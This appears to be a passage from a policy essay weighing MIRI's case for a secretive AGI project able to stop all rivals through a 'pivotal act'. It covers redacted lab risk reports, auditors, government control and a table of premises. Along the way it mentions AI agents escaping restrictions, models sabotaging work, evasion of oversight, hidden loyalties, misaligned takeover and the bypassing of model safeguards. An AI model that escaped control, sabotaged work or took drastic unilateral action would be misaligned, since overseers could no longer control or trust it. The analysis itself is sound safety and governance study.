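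Anthropic expressed more certainty in the public version of an earlier document, its August risk report, than in the private one. The public version put the speedup that AI gave the company's research at less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under two, and it suspected that this was too high, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models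 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic could have published its uncertainty along with its estimate without revealing any secret method. Readers learned of the uncertainty only because METR, an outside evaluator, had seen both versions. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that secrecy hides more from overseers than is needed to keep secrets from rivals, though the discrepancy is small and Anthropic itself gave METR the documents that revealed it.

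Despite the redactions, Cotra concluded from the public version alone that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. Redactions do not always remove the important evidence. METR reviewed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two cases probably differ because a competitor could learn how to speed up its own research from evidence about why another company's research is speeding up, whereas evidence that an agent escaped its restrictions is much less useful to a rival.

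On November 27, Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the company had a case for not publishing the material but could still show the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

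Byrne's distinction is the right one for judging a closed project. The project should keep the recipe from rivals, but that is no reason to keep the evidence from a legislature. Confidential disclosure adds people who could leak, and the politicians among them might be less careful than engineers. The calculation with ten and thirty reviewers suggests that the added risk from a handful of these people would be acceptable, provided that they or their advisers can understand what they read.

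### Who controls a laboratory

MIRI's standard for command covers both legal and practical control, and a board can quickly lose practical control while it still has legal control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. Even a board of perfect alignment experts would have faced the same problem if the employees had disagreed with it.

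One can see this as a failure of oversight or as employees stopping a bad decision. Either way, the outcome depended on people the company could not replace. A project whose AI does most of the research would need its staff much less, so whoever instructed the AI could ignore both the board and the employees.

More recent disputes concern the government's power over the companies. The technology blog Techdirt, which is highly critical of the Trump administration, describes one from March 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had tried to punish Anthropic severely after it asked that AI not make autonomous decisions to kill. Days later, Altman told OpenAI's employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but that "You don't get to weigh in on that." On this view, the government was to decide how the military used the technology.

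In June the administration imposed export controls on two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. According to Techdirt, somebody had found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. A few days later, after White House officials had spoken publicly, Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) blamed a six-year-old grudge of Trump's. That account is hostile, and a government could have had good reasons for stopping a powerful model with faulty safeguards. But outsiders had no reliable way to tell whether the government had acted for safety or because of the grudge.

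MIRI's 2017 standards apply to everyone in the chain of command, but these episodes show that a laboratory does not fully choose who is in it. A laboratory can select its directors but not the president, and it has limited control over what its investors do. A project could try to avoid this problem by hiding from the government, but then no one would have authority over it, which would do little to make it more trustworthy.

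Verification is harder still. If Yudkowsky is right that only people skilled in alignment can recognize the skill in others, a legislature or a court could not certify a technical leader. Good character is no easier to check, because people who have behaved well under ordinary supervision have never been in a position where nobody could stop them. Outsiders can more easily verify arrangements that don't depend on character, such as how many people must approve a large training run, who can change the AI's instructions, and whether anyone could delete the record of what it did.

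### The power to act and the power to rule

A group that can stop every other AGI project can also stop many other things. Yudkowsky recognized this in what he called the "single effective veto point", so he wanted a commitment to the common good. Critics doubt that any such commitment would survive once the group had this power.

People behave decently partly because they need one another. A company has to keep its customers and employees, and a president has to keep voters, generals and allies. A group whose AI could do the work of all these people would lose most of its practical reasons to listen to them. Its members might remain kind, but no outside pressure would keep them so. Such a position also tends to attract people who want power, and they might push aside the founders who made the original promises.

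Some critics would object even to a group that never abused its position. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and everyone living under a kind AGI project would be in a similar position. The usual defense is that domination by decent people would be better than extinction. This defense is strong if those are the only options and the people stay decent. But Yudkowsky himself thinks some futures under the veto would plausibly be worse than extinction. A project that reduces the risk of extinction could therefore make things worse on balance if it raised the chance of those futures enough.

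### Limits on the operators

Defenders of a closed project can answer that a pivotal act does not require unlimited power or secrecy. The operators could build a system for a narrow purpose, let outside auditors inspect it under a promise of secrecy, and put it under legal limits. Each of these measures would help, but they depend on one another.

A narrow system addresses Kokotajlo's worry about temptation quite well. Leaders who fear a trial can't get political advice from an AI that, like the one in Bensinger's sketch, knows only about building one particular machine. But they also have the code, so they could strip out the safety features as easily as any thief. The act may also give them more power than its narrow purpose suggests. Leaders with a machine that can destroy every large computing cluster could spare their own clusters, or threaten a hospital system or a stock exchange that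 depends on one. So somebody other than the operators has to enforce the limits.

Auditors might do this, and by late 2026 they had better access than most people would have expected a few years earlier. In 2025, METR reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Adding six people to a project of 150 would raise the number of potential leakers by only 4 percent. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

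But auditors are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. During the May probe, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Attackers would have reason to try much harder against an auditor that knew the secrets of several laboratories.

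A deeper problem is that secret audits are hard to judge from outside. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators publish only their overall verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can get away with hiring the friendly one. Cotra thinks this matters especially now because the study of how people might lose control of AI is so young. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine its operators. Public evidence also lets competing companies copy one another's safety methods, which are socially and legally difficult for them to share in private. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

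This criticism would apply more strongly to the project MIRI wanted, which would keep almost everything secret and might have only one chance to get the answer right. Several auditors who did not know one another's conclusions could reduce the risk of relying on a single friendly or incompetent one, but they would still need a way to act on what they found. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run, and Anthropic keeps the right to redact. An auditor of a pivotal project would need either a veto or direct access to someone outside the project who had one.

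Whoever held that power would have to get it from the law. Before the act, a court or legislature could require several independent approvals and punish anyone who went around them, and the June shutdown shows that the American government can stop a company's models within days. After the act, no court could force the holders of the AGI to comply. The limits would have to be built into the AI, so that it refused an order to take over the country and perhaps reported whoever gave it. Kokotajlo lists whether an AI should do this among the decisions a tiny group might make in secret. Auditors would have to check that nobody had built in an exception, such as the secret loyalties that worry Forethought.

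An AI that reliably obeyed the law would also refuse to carry out most pivotal acts. Breaking into foreign data centers or destroying other people's chips is a crime almost everywhere, unless a government with the authority to approve it has done so. The operators could let their AI break the law in this one case, but its obedience would then depend on their judgment again, and they could make a second exception the same way. They could instead ask one or more governments to authorize the act in advance. That would make the limits much more credible, but it would also reveal the plan to those governments before the project had the power to carry it out.

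## Which premises each demand depends on

A project that asked governments to authorize its act in advance would lose some of its secrecy, but it would still need a lead, good security and trustworthy leaders. The demands depend on different premises, so a person who rejects one premise may still have to accept much of what MIRI wanted. Each row of the table changes one premise and keeps the others the same. The numbers continue the earlier example, in which alignment takes 12 months and the act takes 3.

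| If this were true | Long lead | Closure | Opsec | Trustworthy command | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders with equal AI can hold off attackers | No | Mostly no | Yes, less strict | Yes, less strict | No |
| Rivals need decades to catch up | Exists already | Yes, if ideas are what rivals lack | Yes | Yes, more than before | Exists already |
| Several projects arrive together | Impossible | Only against outsiders | Mainly against outsiders | Yes, in every project | Only by merger or pact |
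| Governments can stop dangerous projects | No | Depends on the plan | Yes, unless nobody builds dangerous systems | Yes, in governments too | No, but a joint veto remains |
| A weak, safe act would work | Short or none | Less | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alignment takes four weeks | About 4 months | Yes, for less time | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless rivals adopt the method |

The table has no separate row for the premise that some rival will be reckless. Without that premise, nobody would need to be stopped, and the results would resemble those in the first row.

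### If defenders can hold off attackers

Without offense dominance, aligned AI could hold off an equally capable attacker, so no careful project would have to get far ahead and stop every rival beforehand. Careful developers would still have to stay near the front, because this row assumes that the defenders' AI is as good as the attackers', which Yudkowsky did not expect.

The premise is also hard to remove. Scher and colleagues argue that defense may eventually win, but too late. For the first row to apply, defenders would need to succeed from the beginning in every field where a single defeat is fatal.

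Opsec still matters in this row, but less. Forethought points out that security against theft becomes more important the more AI helps to create strongly offense-dominant technologies. Without such technologies, thieves could still use a stolen model for fraud or spying, but their victims could recover.

Trustworthy command matters wherever one group has far more power than the rest, whether or not it plans a pivotal act. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that the institution governing a dominant project would be extremely important, and that having several projects could relieve much of the worry about that institution. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could come to dominate through speed alone. If AI progress is fast and concentrated enough, that project decides what happens next. It could publish its models or give the weights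 to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

### If rivals arrive much later or all at once

If rivals need decades to catch up, the leader has far more than 15 months and can spend the extra time on alignment. A pivotal act becomes less urgent, though somebody will catch up eventually. Whether keeping the project closed still matters depends on why the rivals are slow. A leaked design won't help them much if they lack chips and power plants, but if they lack an idea, secrecy may be the only thing keeping them behind. If a leak cut the labor to a tenth, as Yudkowsky guessed, a team that would have needed 20 years might need two.

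If several projects reach dangerous AGI at the same time, none of them has the lead it needs, because alignment and the act still take 15 months. The plan then fails, although anyone acting alone would still need a lead. People who accept the other premises would have a strong reason to merge the projects or agree on a halt before AGI arrives. The leading American companies are two or three months apart in 2026, which is much closer to this case than to a gap of decades.

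### If a weak act would work

A weak system that could do the job safely would probably arrive before dangerous AGI. Let W be the number of months between the two. The project can start that much earlier, so the requirement becomes

L + W ≥ A + P

where A is now the time needed to make the weak system reliable. Suppose the system arrives six months early, takes one month to make reliable and needs three months for the act. The project then has two months to spare with no lead at all, and even a project two months behind the front could finish in time.

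If a system that can stop every AGI project in the world is relatively easy to build, it wouldn't much matter which project used it, and a government could hire one to do so. But the system would be a weapon even if it had no dangerous goals of its own. A thief could use it against its builders, and more groups would have the chance to misuse it because it is easier to build. The demands for operational security and trustworthy command therefore still hold.

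### If governments can do the preventing

A laboratory doesn't need a long lead if governments can stop dangerous projects. It is harder to predict who will demand closure, because people with similar fears have designed opposite policies. MIRI's draft treaty forbids the most dangerous research, which would leave little of it to keep secret. *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would instead let research continue under what Axios describes as a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China.

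One of the scenario's supplements, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would make nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public immediately. If competitors could see every discovery at once, companies would have much less reason to race for better algorithms. The supplement compares three ways of continuing the research, with very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders:

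- About 67 percent would leak under full research transparency.
- About 47 percent would leak if researchers worked inside a security boundary with auditors, but could go home.
- About 14 percent would leak if researchers could neither leave nor send information out.

The authors prefer the first option because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If their estimates are even roughly right, the middle option isn't very secret either, since researchers can remember an algorithm and repeat it outside.

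All three options protect the model weights against theft by states. The authors think leaked weights would help secret projects and increase misuse. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2017, they don't think a leak would necessarily be fatal. Under full transparency, data could leave the research centers at only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, a thief who somehow used the whole allowance would need more than 11 days to send them out.

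The clearest exception to the need for opsec is a complete ban that starts before anyone has built a dangerous system. There would be no such system to steal, although governments would still have to guard chips and some older research.

Under these plans, no single laboratory could block further AI development, but the United States and China together still could. Anyone who can reliably prevent every dangerous project has something like a veto, so abandoning the pivotal act removes only a veto held by one developer.

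A single project might also arise for political reasons. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The commenter thought a government takeover would appeal to voters and that American law already allowed one. Such a takeover could produce a closed national project even if every rival were careful.

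### How the lead depends on alignment

According to a note added to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a project needs a lead because alignment is difficult, and it needs closure and opsec because it needs that lead. If alignment is quick, the main reason for a long lead no longer holds.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared careful AI development with surgery. He suggested that surgeons probably take at least 50 percent longer to operate on people than they would on equally complex large plants if they could acceptably kill a tenth of the plants. The comparison makes some delay plausible, but it is no basis for estimating whether alignment will take a month or a decade.

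If alignment takes four weeks and the act still takes three months, the required lead falls from 15 months to about four. The same sum gives the most time a project can spend on alignment, which is its lead minus the three months for the act:

- A lead of two or three months, like OpenAI's over its nearest American competitors in May 2026, leaves no time for alignment.
- A lead of seven months, the average American lead over China, leaves four months.
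- A lead of 14 months, the longest in the same data, leaves 11 months.

Easy alignment would therefore make the plan feasible against China before making it feasible against other American companies. Using AI for alignment research might shorten the work, but Scher and colleagues warn that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable AGIs would have a better chance but are more dangerous to build.

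Easy alignment could also remove the need for the act. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company could share its alignment method with competitors, outrun them, or stop them through regulation or sabotage. Sharing works only if competitors choose to use the method. If it makes their AI much slower or weaker, those who are racing hard will refuse, and somebody will again have to outrun or stop them.

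A method that took only three weeks but halved an AI's usefulness would reduce the lead the project needs, but it wouldn't persuade rivals to adopt it. Even a method that barely reduced usefulness wouldn't stop someone from ordering an obedient AGI to attack, which was Herd's worry.

The roadmap also shows why a company might want a lead without planning a pivotal act. In its plan, the company improves its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety work, then pauses and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. Every extra month helps, but no particular number of months is enough. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome. It also considers a strategy that requires no lead, in which the company lets competitors overtake it, puts everything into safety work, and gives the results to the new leader.

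Weak security could even let American companies slow down without losing much of their lead over China. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models and algorithms, it would slow when American progress did. The companies would still face all the other dangers of theft.

### Two accounts of what matters most

In 2022, a commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Bensinger reconstructed Yudkowsky's reasoning in four steps:

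1. A "hard takeoff" is likely, in which one AI rapidly gains enormous power.
2. Somebody therefore needs a pivotal act to prevent an unaligned superintelligence.
3. A safe AI design matters strategically only if it can do something concrete that makes such an act possible.
4. Safety researchers should therefore think about the concrete actions their system will take.

The commenter added that the reasoning assumes alignment is hard. A sudden jump would support several of the premises, because aligned systems would be too weak to defend anyone and governments would have little time to react. But Bensinger and Herd both thought a pivotal act would be needed even without a jump. Another participant noted that slow progress might make the act harder, since weaker AIs would already have used up the opportunities it relied on.

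The four steps also don't explain why a laboratory should be the one to act, since governments would prevent the same disaster if they stopped training before the jump. The jump doesn't explain the need for a long lead either, because that depends mainly on how long alignment takes.

Bensinger (2023) argued in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that his high estimate of the risk depends on strong claims about AI but only weak ones about people. One of the weak claims is that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another is that humanity doesn't consistently increase its effort to match a problem's importance and difficulty.

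Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a funder of AI safety work, said that MIRI's argument seemed almost more about sociology than computer science. As he understood it, MIRI expected people to react too late and governments to be ineffective. He thought this made MIRI seem overconfident, because people don't regard sociology as predictable.

The writer Stefan Schubert objected that nine of the ten reasons in an earlier list by Bensinger were about AI systems and only one was about society's response. He thought this was fine for a warning, which is meant to provoke a response, but not for a forecast, which has to take the response into account. He also argued that if the outcome depends on society's response, and that response is uncertain, then high confidence in disaster is unjustified.

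Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of his main reasons for hope, but he thought the necessary response was too large to be likely. He would expect a catastrophe even if public panic delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055. He thought he could predict, without a detailed theory of politics, that civilization would fail at something much harder than anything it had done before.

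This defends his estimate of the risk better than it defends a closed project. Moskovitz counted regulation, cooperation between competitors and decisions about open-sourcing as parts of society's response, and all three affect how much time a careful project has. Bensinger himself said that people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might also disagree about whether a good project has 8 months or 12 to complete its pivotal act. If alignment took 6 months and the act took 3, the project would fail with 8 months and succeed with 12. He also granted that society partly determines how hard alignment is, because the AGI's task depends on what other people would do with AGI.

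In three rows of the table, the changed premise is mainly technical: whether defense works, whether a weak act exists, or how long alignment takes. In the row on governments, the changed premise is about society, and that change alone removes the need for one laboratory to have a long lead. Bensinger's weak claim about fifty companies is a good reason to think somebody must stop reckless projects, but it doesn't show that a laboratory would do this better than governments.

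His reasoning about difficult tasks also counts against both plans. A civilization that can't agree on a treaty is unlikely to produce a laboratory with a long lead, excellent security and leaders everyone can trust. Weak claims about people aren't enough to choose between the two plans, because the choice depends on how governments and laboratories are each likely to behave.
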